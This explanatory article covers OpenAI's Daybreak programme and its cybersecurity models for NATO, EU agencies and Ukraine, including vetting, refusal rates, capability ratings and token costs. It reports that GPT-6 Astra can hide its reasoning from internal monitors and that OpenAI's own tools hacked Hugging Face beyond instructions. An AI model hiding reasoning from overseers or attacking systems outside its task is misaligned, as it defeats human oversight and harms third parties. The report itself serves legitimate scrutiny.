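# OpenAI's cybersecurity AI for NATO and allied cyber agencies (November 2026)

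## The announcement of 17 November 2026 and the terms it uses

By late 2026 NATO, two cybersecurity bodies of the European Union and several European governments had access to AI models from the American company OpenAI and used them to look for and repair weaknesses in software. The main public account of that work is OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, posted on its website on 17 November 2026. All of this work is connected to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving vetted defenders its cybersecurity models and tools for authorised work.

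Two of the organisations that OpenAI named are linked to NATO. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) runs and protects the alliance's networks, and OpenAI works with it to give NATO's core institutions access to the models. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn does research and training. It also runs what FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the largest live-fire cyber defence exercise, in which teams protect thousands of systems from real-time attacks. OpenAI supported a different CCDCOE exercise, Crossed Swords, which ran from 2 to 6 November according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026).

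ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. It contributes to policy, works on security certification and helps member states prepare for attacks. CERT-EU is the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which runs the country's digital policy, is OpenAI's partner for defending civilian infrastructure. OpenAI and Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco announced Ukraine's access on 23 September. The company also listed national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. These agencies advise their governments on security and help coordinate responses to attacks. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, an article for the trade site Help Net Security, identifies the French agency as ANSSI but does not name the other two. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer incident response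 team, is mentioned separately for its work on router flaws.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

An invented example illustrates most of the terms. Suppose a ministry lets citizens upload documents, and a small free program called PageTurn converts them for display. PageTurn sets aside memory for a title of 256 characters but copies in the document's title without checking its length. A title of 4,000 characters overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the program keeps the address of its next instruction. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the ministry's server run the attacker's commands. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not allow. The specially built document is an exploit, a working means of using the flaw.

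A defender could find the missing check by source-code review, in which a person or an AI model reads PageTurn's code, notices that nothing limits the title's length, and traces whether an outsider's upload can reach that line. A defender could also test the running program by feeding it thousands of odd documents and waiting for a crash. Reading the code alone may raise a false alarm, because another part of the ministry's system might already reject long titles, while testing reveals real crashes but only for the documents the tester thought to try. This difference matters for the EU figures in OpenAI's announcement because the EU review examined source code and not live applications, according to Fox and Lion, citing another outlet, The Defiant.

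An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools as it goes. Given this search, an agent could list PageTurn's files, read those that handle uploads, identify the title code as a likely weak point, write a test document, run it on a private copy and study the crash. CERT-EU built a system of this kind in early 2026 from publicly available models. Its April 2026 post, *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, describes several specialised agents that share a store of findings and work through the stages of a professional break-in test, from scouting the target to proposing a repair.

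An agent uses tokens for everything it reads or writes. Tokens are the units of text that models process, and each is often a word or part of a word. If PageTurn has 50,000 lines of about ten tokens each, reading it once takes half a million tokens. An agent that goes over the code twenty times uses ten million before it writes its report. The 300 billion tokens a month in OpenAI's account of NATO measure how much text went through the models.

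The agent's finding is still unconfirmed. It goes privately to PageTurn's maintainers, the people responsible for the program, who repeat the crash and judge whether the flaw is genuine. A confirmation rate is the share of assessed reports that maintainers judge genuine. The maintainers then write a patch, in this case two lines that reject any title over 256 characters, and check that ordinary documents still open. The finder publishes the flaw only once the patch is ready, which is called coordinated disclosure.

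Once the patch is published, the ministry has to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Attackers can compare the old version of PageTurn with the new one, see the two added lines and work out what was missing.

### Why cyber agencies wanted the models

Coordinated disclosure works best when defenders find the flaw first, but CERT-EU argued in its April post that they often no longer do. It cited an estimate from Google's M-Trends 2026 report that the mean time to exploit a newly disclosed vulnerability had fallen from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days, meaning that attacks came, on average, a week before the patch.

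CERT-EU concluded that exploitation "typically" comes before the patch, but an average cannot establish that, because a handful of flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months can make it negative. If attackers exploited three out of ten flaws 70 days before the patch and the other seven 20 days after it, the mean would be exactly minus seven days, even though a patch was available in time in seven of the ten cases.

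Evidence beyond that number also supported the case for urgency. CERT-EU estimated that large organisations usually take 30 to 60 days to patch, which is slow even against an attacker who starts work only when the patch appears and needs a few days. It also reported that, for two years running, the most damaging attacks on EU institutions had come through flaws in internet-facing software. AI tools for finding and exploiting flaws had also just improved sharply. In April 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities on its own, some in decades-old code. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, the model produced working exploits 181 times in several hundred attempts, compared with two for its predecessor.

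Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work, so public bodies outside this group had to use weaker models. CERT-EU advised organisations to use AI to search their own systems for flaws before an adversary did. It warned that models can report vulnerabilities that do not exist, misjudge how serious a flaw is, or propose patches that cause new problems. Defenders have to check every finding, which gives them more work than an attacker who needs only one working exploit.

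In a July 2026 paper, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models to become about as capable as frontier models, the most capable of the day, within 9 to 12 months. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, so vetting users would then no longer keep the capability from attackers. ENISA began drafting the paper in May, so the forecast falls somewhere between early and mid-2027.

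ENISA gives little support for this forecast. Its sentence has one footnote, to a blog post by AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding vulnerabilities, and the same sentence makes a separate claim about what existing models can do when experts use them. CERT-EU had been more cautious, saying that the gap was narrowing but that the deepest exploitation skills of models like Mythos Preview would probably stay limited to closed models for longer.

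ENISA was at least as concerned about what happens after flaws are found. One industry representative told the agency that their organisation's entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had risen from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used frontier tools. The paper recommended moving resources from finding flaws to sorting and repairing them. The people ENISA consulted also wanted European organisations to have access to AI models and to develop their own. By then access had become a diplomatic matter. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reported that European allies were pressing for American models whose release the US government controlled.

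Later ENISA findings support the concern about speed. In September, ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, gave a figure of 60.4% for vulnerability exploitation as a route to unauthorised access. In November the agency judged that AI was industrialising attacks and shortening the time to exploitation, as reported in Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). It still rated the threat to the EU as "substantial", according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026).

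*EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reported the same week that 45% of the IT service providers ENISA surveyed took over three months to patch critical systems. Better models alone may not help these firms much, because finding vulnerabilities faster mostly adds to their backlog of patches.

The date set in the open-weight forecast has not yet arrived. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reported in October that ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. The headline of Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026), from 2 December, illustrates how quickly frontier models have improved in the meantime. An open-weight model that matches the best systems of mid-2026 by the spring of 2027 could be dangerous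 even if it trails the closed models available then.

### Who made each claim

EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) and Zorz's article on NATO both follow OpenAI's post closely. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) covered the news for the defence site Defense One. Confirmation of OpenAI's account would have to come from the public bodies themselves, or from the vendors and maintainers who dealt with the flaws, rather than from press reports that repeat it.

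| Claim | Who made it | Who else has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's core institutions have access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through work with the NCIA | OpenAI | The NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, spoke of scaling up adoption in a statement that OpenAI published |
| NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month | OpenAI | Nobody in the press reports; Browne mentioned token consumption but gave no number |
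| Participants in Crossed Swords built, deployed and evaluated AI agents with Daybreak | OpenAI | Tucker reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help |
| With OpenAI's models, ENISA found four flaws in programs that EU institutions use, and all four now have published patches | OpenAI | Nobody in the press reports, which do not identify the four |
| Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential flaws they assessed | ENISA and CERT-EU, in a joint report of November 2026 that OpenAI cited | The verdicts are the maintainers' own |
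| CERT Polska found six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software with help from OpenAI models | OpenAI | MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska checked them, by OpenAI's account |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure | OpenAI | Ukraine's consul general joined in announcing the access in September, before any results |
| National agencies in France, Germany and Poland have received cyber models | OpenAI | No agency statement in the press reports |

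The 95% comes from ENISA and CERT-EU's review of 27 software projects and covers only the potential flaws that maintainers had assessed. The figure is easy to mistake for NATO's own result in the one-line summary of Zorz's article, which mentions it in the same sentence as NATO's 300 billion tokens. The article itself keeps the two separate.

The 95% rate comes from a review that used several companies' models, and EconoTimes points out that OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own. Neither EconoTimes nor Zorz reports how many flaws NATO found or what share of them proved genuine.

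### Which models NATO received

OpenAI wrote that NATO's institutions have access to "advanced cybersecurity models". Defense One's headline changed this to the "most advanced" cybersecurity AI, which could mean OpenAI's best or the best anyone has. OpenAI's phrase supports neither reading. The headline has some basis, because OpenAI wrote a few lines later of defenders putting "frontier models" to work, which places NATO's tools among the most capable available without ranking them first. The headline's "gives" is also slightly inaccurate, because OpenAI was describing use that had already begun.

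OpenAI's paragraph on the NCIA does not name a model, and neither do the reports by EconoTimes, Zorz, and Fox and Lion. Several models are plausible candidates. CERT-EU's April post mentions GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had adapted from a general model for defensive work and offered to verified defenders. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI updated that model's successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only vetted security companies and researchers could use. In September, *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reported that ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more powerful general model.

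None of these accounts links a specific model to NATO. ENISA is an EU body with its own arrangements, so its work with GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence of what the NCIA has. NATO may well have used more than one model over the year, since OpenAI referred to "models" in the plural and replaced its cyber versions every few months. Without a model name or date, readers cannot use test scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber or GPT-6 Astra to judge how well NATO's tools perform.

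## Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for defenders

OpenAI sells its general models to almost anyone, but it gives its specialised cybersecurity models only to "trusted defenders", its term for people and organisations it has vetted through Daybreak. NATO and Ukraine's digital ministry both have access through Daybreak, Zorz reports, so the programme's rules govern what they can do with the models.

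### Why ordinary models turn defenders away

When an engineer at a ministry reads about a newly published flaw in the software behind its website, the quickest way to learn whether the site is vulnerable is to run a small program that triggers the flaw. An intruder needs the same program to break in, and would ask a model for it in much the same words. Answering both requests would help the intruder, but refusing both would leave the engineer unsure whether the site is vulnerable, a dilemma known as the dual-use problem.

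*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how OpenAI's models responded to a user who wanted a working demonstration of a published flaw in React Server Components, a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a version checker or detection rules instead. The same model with trusted access wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable practice server to run it on, but refused to test it against a live website. Only the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead with that request, and it tested its work on a local practice machine.

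Refusals like these have two causes. Software around the model screens requests for signs of hacking and blocks some of them. The model has also learned in training to decline certain requests, and it still declines them when the screening is off. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often models answered requests for advanced work such as developing exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, answered 1.5% of them by default and 2.0% with the access that removes the screening. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, answered 95.0%.

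Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals in this test therefore came from its training, and removing the screening did very little for defenders who needed this kind of help. The test counted all answers, correct or not, and left out simpler defensive requests, where the screening may matter more.

Holding the models back is worthwhile only if defenders can use the extra time. OpenAI argues on its *Defense Factory* page that they can, because defenders can give AI agents direct access to their own code and use frontier models while attackers rely on open-weight ones. But attackers can read open-source code just as easily, so for much of the software that public bodies run, the better model is the only advantage left. ENISA expected open-weight models to catch up by mid-2027 at the latest.

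### From February to November 2026

OpenAI introduced its vetting system, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*. In March it released a preview of Codex Security, which uses OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find flaws in code and propose patches. On 7 May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. Daybreak followed the same month. The trade site CyberScoop described it as Codex combined with three levels of model access: GPT-5.5 for general use, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

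Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* that OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. By then the emphasis had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* called patching the bigger bottleneck, which was also ENISA's view.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the vetted levels into Daybreak Blue, for most security teams, and Daybreak Red, for those that do advanced research or authorised attacks to test systems. It released GPT-5.6-Cyber the same day, partly because security researchers had complained about refusals from its predecessor. The earlier model had answered only 57.3% of the advanced requests. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of Red customers.

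OpenAI presented two more tools on 12 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) described them the next day. Daybreak Red Team, a tool distinct from the access level called Daybreak Red, uses several agents to test web applications and confirm flaws. Daybreak Defense Factory prepares patches. OpenAI's announcement about NATO came only five days later, so most of the work it describes probably relied on older tools.

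### Who can apply and what they get

Individuals, companies and governments apply by separate routes. An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI then turns off password sign-in and codes sent by email or text message for that account. It gave existing individual users until 1 October to meet these requirements or lose access. For companies, an administrator must submit the application inside OpenAI's products.

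OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills and the work they plan to do. It also weighs their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely and the risk of giving them access. Neither completing every step nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval.

After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and in the Codex app the user then turns it on for each request. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval and a verified security setup. Customers can use it through the API, OpenAI's interface for other software, only from internet addresses on an approved list.

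The levels stood as follows at the end of November.

| Level | General models | Specialised cyber models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary safeguards on all | None | Code review, patching, planning against likely threats |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol; ordinary safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | None | Sorting reported flaws, malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking patches |
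| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on all of these | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval; GPT-5.5-Cyber for existing users | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research, with permission |

Blue users therefore have to choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one with the same restrictions for them as for any other customer. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said Blue users would get access to the model's advanced security work after an initial group of testers. By 30 November it had given this access only to Blue users inside organisations that also had Red approval.

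The Daybreak plug-in for Codex contains Defense Factory and Red Team, and OpenAI presents the Blue and Red levels as the way to do work outside the plug-in. An earlier plug-in, Codex Security, has many of the same functions. It identifies which threats matter for a particular program, explores how an attacker might proceed, tests suspected flaws in isolation and proposes patches for a person to review.

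It is unclear which level a body like NATO would get. OpenAI has an application form for governments, but its help page says Red is open only to "approved business and enterprise organizations". That sentence answers a question about individuals, so OpenAI may not have meant to exclude public agencies. *OpenAI opens its Daybreak cyber defence programme to Ukraine* (Stan, 2026) lists authorised work such as reviewing older software and testing fixes, most of which would fit within Blue.

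### What stays forbidden, and how OpenAI checks

Users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access, build it into a product or extend it to customers. OpenAI also forbids any use that compromises a system without authorisation or exceeds the authorisation given.

In May OpenAI listed what trusted access would unblock, including searching for flaws, analysing malware and studying programs without their source code. It said its safeguards would still block activities such as credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. By August the boundary had become less clear. OpenAI published an example that month in which GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that gets past a Mac's password protections to read a browser's saved cookies. Blue refused the same request. A professional tester and a thief could both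 use such a tool, so at the Red level OpenAI depends heavily on knowing who the user is.

OpenAI can also check identity more easily than permission. A passport or hardware key can help show who someone is, but not that a ministry has agreed to a test of its servers. OpenAI relies on legal attestations of permission and makes users responsible for staying within the approved scope. The newer tools add some technical limits. Red Team works in isolated environments, with controls over which applications its agents can reach, and OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set.

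OpenAI has published less about how it monitors approved users. It lists monitoring among Daybreak's controls and encourages customers to use an automatic review that can block an agent's risky actions. For its own work with Astra, it described monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can interrupt dangerous activity. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors, which would weaken that check.

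Monitoring raises another concern for public agencies, because their requests may describe flaws that nobody has patched yet. Daybreak approval does not include Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's data, so agencies that want it must arrange it separately.

The main help page describes no procedure for withdrawing access after misuse and no way to appeal a rejected application. An organisation's administrators can switch Daybreak off for their own staff. OpenAI can also retire a model, and will remove the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. A ministry can't tell from either of these how much notice it would get if OpenAI decided to end its access.

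### One authorised job, from scan to tested patch

In a hypothetical example of how the November tools work together, a ministry runs an online service, written by its own staff, where citizens store documents. Before any agent starts, a manager decides which code and test systems the agents may access. An engineer then connects the ministry's code repository to Defense Factory and chooses whether to scan the whole main version or selected folders. A deep scan goes over the code several times and uses more tokens.

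The agent reads the code and finds three ways to open a document, one of which doesn't check that the document belongs to the person asking. The flaw is still only suspected, so Red Team runs a private copy of the service with two made-up citizens and tries to open one citizen's document from the other's account. The attempt succeeds, which confirms the flaw, and Red Team saves the evidence. A person at the ministry decides how urgent the repair is.

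Defense Factory traces the problem through the code and writes a patch that adds the missing check. An engineer reviews the patch and notices that it would lock out caseworkers, who use the third route to handle citizens' applications. The agent could not have learned this from the code, so the engineer explains it and asks for a revised version. Red Team repeats its attempt against the new patch and fails to open the document, while citizens and caseworkers can still open the ones they need. The engineer then merges the patch into the main version, and someone checks the repair again once it is running on the real service.

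Pogorelec reports that engineers review and test patches before merging them. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI also says that people review important changes and independently verify fixes after installation. However, OpenAI expects teams to automate more of the process over time, so people may not keep their present control over each patch. An engineer who might well notice the caseworkers when reading three patches a day probably would not when having to approve three hundred.

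### How capable the models are

OpenAI grades its models' most dangerous skills under its Preparedness Framework. The top grade for cybersecurity is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber one grade lower, at High.

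GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical, according to its system card, OpenAI's account of the model's risks and safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating. It reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The Firefox result is especially strong evidence that the model is useful to defenders, because Mozilla assessed the flaws itself and released fixes.

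The security company Irregular tested Astra separately and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems. However, the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of Critical, since that definition refers to hardened systems. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", or Irregular's set-up may not have brought out everything the model can do.

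On ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%. GPT-6 Cyber's lead over Astra, which is on general release, is modest. Specialisation does not always help, as GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5.6 Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. Much of what Red adds is permission to use skills that the general models already have. Astra's safeguards are therefore the public's main protection, and anyone who got around them would have much of what Red offers without applying.

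### The dispute over vetting

Vetting makes misuse harder to hide. To use the cyber models, a person has to give OpenAI an identity and a purpose, or steal someone else's access, and then work under monitoring. If OpenAI refused everyone, attackers could still use open-weight models, but defenders would lose their head start. The benefit to approved users can be large. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's August post that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished tasks in less than a day that earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. SpecterOps was an early partner, so its experience may not be typical.

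Small defenders have the most reason to object. A volunteer who maintains widely used software can apply for Blue but not Red, and has to pay for a plan and a hardware key. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups such as local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The subsidy lowers the cost but does not make a volunteer working alone eligible for Red.

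Small teams may benefit more from the models' results than from access to the models. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, experts from the security firm Trail of Bits check the models' findings and help to develop patches, and the maintainers decide what to accept. By the start of November, it had covered 65 open-source projects, raised 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458 (69%). Some of the rest may still have been waiting for a decision. A project like this can help a volunteer who would never have passed the vetting, but only if someone picks their program.

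The objection to a private company doing the vetting is harder to answer. OpenAI decides who counts as a trusted defender, and a rejected applicant may not learn which of its broad criteria they failed. The company also has a commercial interest in whom it admits. However, OpenAI knows its models best and can change the rules within days, as it did for Blue users in late November. Government licensing would be slower, and an attack might come before a licence was granted. But the need for speed doesn't justify leaving out published grounds for refusal or an outside appeal, and OpenAI could add both without giving up control of the models. The objection is stronger for European agencies because OpenAI and Anthropic, which also restricts its strongest cyber models, are both American companies.

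OpenAI has done the most about stolen accounts. A hardware key defeats most attempts to trick someone into giving away a password, and the list of approved internet addresses makes a stolen GPT-6 Cyber credential much less useful outside the customer's network. These measures do less against an approved employee who misuses their access, or an intruder who already controls an approved employee's computer. In May OpenAI also let organisations simply attest that their sign-in resisted phishing.

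Vetting users does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI was still investigating in August how its own tools had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved and that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the attack. If so, caution matters most where those safeguards are reduced, as in Daybreak Red. OpenAI partly accepted this in August, acknowledging that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from "misuse or misalignment" and advising customers to keep work with them away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

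### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that predicted AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". More than 100 companies signed it at first, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Cisco, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) also named the security firm CrowdStrike and the card companies Visa and Mastercard. The total later passed 150, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*, and the signatories included Hugging Face.

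The signatories asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as a live incident, using cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. They asked security companies to help infrastructure operators install tools and check that repairs work. They asked governments to pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, and to expand trusted access programmes faster. They asked AI companies to provide access, funding and training, and to make sure people can trace an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.

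Many of the signatories sell the models and security services that the letter recommends, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond the warning. Such evidence includes the Firefox flaws and the attack on Hugging Face. The letter's weakness is that it commits nobody to a sum of money, a number of defenders or a deadline. It also leaves open who should decide which defenders to trust. The signatories wanted governments to help expand the access programmes but did not propose that anyone outside the companies set the rules or hear complaints.

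## NATO's communications agency and 300 billion tokens a month

The NCIA runs NATO's networks and buys much of the technology for them from private companies. Its NATO Cyber Security Centre monitors those networks for threats and coordinates the response to attacks, according to a notice the NCIA (2026) published on 5 August. The centre is the obvious place to use OpenAI's models, though OpenAI names only the agency as its partner.

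OpenAI wrote that this partnership gives access to "NATO's core institutions" but has not said which ones. They are most likely the headquarters in Brussels, the two strategic commands (Allied Command Operations in Belgium and Allied Command Transformation in Virginia) and NATO's agencies, including the NCIA. The word "core" suggests that the armed forces and ministries of the 32 member states are not included, and OpenAI describes its work with national governments separately.

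How the agency uses the models is only slightly clearer. OpenAI says that defenders use Daybreak to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm vulnerabilities, and develop and test patches, but that list describes the whole programme. An article in the American magazine The National Interest, which Russian state media translated as *Учения у границ России* (Сучу, 2026), presents much the same list as what the models will do for NATO. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) provide better evidence in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*. They reported on 2 December that the alliance was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Neither OpenAI nor the NCIA has published an example of a flaw that the agency found or repaired this way.

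### Start date, contract and classified networks

The start date of the work is unpublished. In March 2026, Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* reported that OpenAI was considering a deal to supply AI for NATO's unclassified networks, and that the talks could still fail. By 17 November, OpenAI could give a monthly peak for NATO's use, so the work had probably been going on for some months. If it came out of the March talks, it began between the spring and October. But those talks may have concerned something else, such as a general assistant for office staff.

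The contract is unpublished too, including its value, its length and whether other companies could compete for it. The NCIA does announce some purchases. In *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards*, it named Anduril, Palantir and Athea as winners of contracts for a system to share information between air commands. Each company will install its product in NATO's own environment for testing in realistic missions and then make a final offer, and NATO will choose one. The lack of a similar notice about OpenAI doesn't show impropriety, since the agency may have bought access through an existing contract with another supplier or may regard the work as a trial.

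Nobody has said publicly whether the models run on classified networks. According to Techzine, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first seemed to describe a deal covering all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson later told reporters that he had misspoken. Six months later, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that NATO had approved Amazon's cloud business for the lowest of its four classification levels, after an evaluation by Spain's CCN. Since one of the world's largest cloud companies reached that level only in September, OpenAI's models were probably not handling NATO's secrets through an ordinary cloud service in November. They could still run on an isolated network. Сучу mentions that OpenAI has an agreement with the Pentagon to use its technology on classified military networks, but an American approval would not settle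 the question for NATO.

Classified systems could benefit even if no model ever ran on them. For example, if a secret planning system used an open-source program to display maps, the NCIA could use a model on an ordinary network to search the program's public code for flaws, then carry the patch to the secret system by hand. The model would never see a secret document. The agency would still need some care, because an outsider could learn what its secret systems run from the list of programs it asked about.

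### What 300 billion tokens amount to

OpenAI puts NATO's use at "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month". "Up to" marks a peak, so NATO may have reached 300 billion only once. The Russian version of the National Interest article says NATO uses "approximately" 300 billion a month, which loses the distinction between peak and regular use. As EconoTimes noted, OpenAI did not specify the period the figure covers, so the total is unknown. If NATO's use had doubled every month for six months to reach 300 billion, the total would be about 591 billion, or 98 billion a month on average. Steady use at the peak would have given 1,800 billion over the same six months.

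OpenAI does not say how much of the total was input to the models and how much was output from them. It also does not define "raw", which probably means that repeated text counts in full each time a model processes it.

Three hundred billion tokens a month is about 10 billion a day, or 116,000 a second. People typing questions could hardly produce that much text, so software must be feeding the models most of it, as AI agents routinely do. A language model does not retain the previous steps of a task by itself, so the software around it typically resends the whole record at each step, including the instructions, opened files, test results and the model's own notes.

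A hypothetical agent might take 100 steps to search a program for flaws, with each step adding 2,000 tokens to its record. It rereads the whole record each time, so it reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last. In total it reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100), or 10.1 million tokens. It writes at most 200,000 tokens, and probably far fewer, because much of the record is code and test results.

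If all of NATO's agents worked like this one, 300 billion tokens would cover about 29,700 runs a month, or nearly 1,000 a day. This is only an illustration, and small differences in the agent's design greatly change the number of runs.

| Invented agent | Tokens read in one run | Runs that 300 billion tokens would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, rereading its full record | 10.1 million | About 29,700 |
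| 200 steps, rereading its full record | 40.2 million | About 7,500 |
| 100 steps, with the record cut to its latest 20,000 tokens | 1.9 million | About 157,000 |

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens the agent reads, because it takes twice as many steps and its record is on average twice as long. Trimming the record saves four-fifths of the tokens but may make the agent forget something it needs, such as a check it saw in a file 60 steps earlier. OpenAI's figure of 300 billion tokens could therefore represent 7,500 long investigations or 157,000 in which the agent rereads less of its record.

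### What the tokens might cost

In a peak month, the bill would be $300,000 for each dollar of the average price per million tokens, or $600,000 at $2 and $1.5 million at $5. NATO's price is unpublished, and OpenAI's list prices alone are not enough to calculate the bill, because large customers can often negotiate and the average depends heavily on how NATO uses the models.

AI companies generally charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Many also heavily discount input that the model has recently processed. The discount matters most for agents, because 9.9 million of the 10.1 million tokens that the 100-step agent reads are repeats.

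At invented prices of $5 per million tokens for new input, 50 cents for repeated input and $30 for output, one run would cost $56.50 without the discount for repeated input and $11.95 with it, assuming the agent writes the full 200,000 tokens. Counting output, the monthly total covers about 29,100 runs, which would cost $1.65 million without the discount and about $350,000 with it. Half of the lower bill pays for output, which makes up only 2% of the tokens.

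NATO is unlikely to receive any of OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidised access. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the programme gives priority to defenders short of resources. Neither OpenAI nor NATO has said that NATO benefits from it.

The token bill also leaves out the cost of checking what the agents find. If each of the 29,100 runs a month produced one suspected flaw that took an engineer an hour to check, NATO would need about 180 full-time engineers. Even if only one run in ten reported anything, it would need 18. Their salaries could easily equal the lower of the two token bills, and hiring them would be much harder than buying more tokens.

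### Browne on speed, cost and competing products

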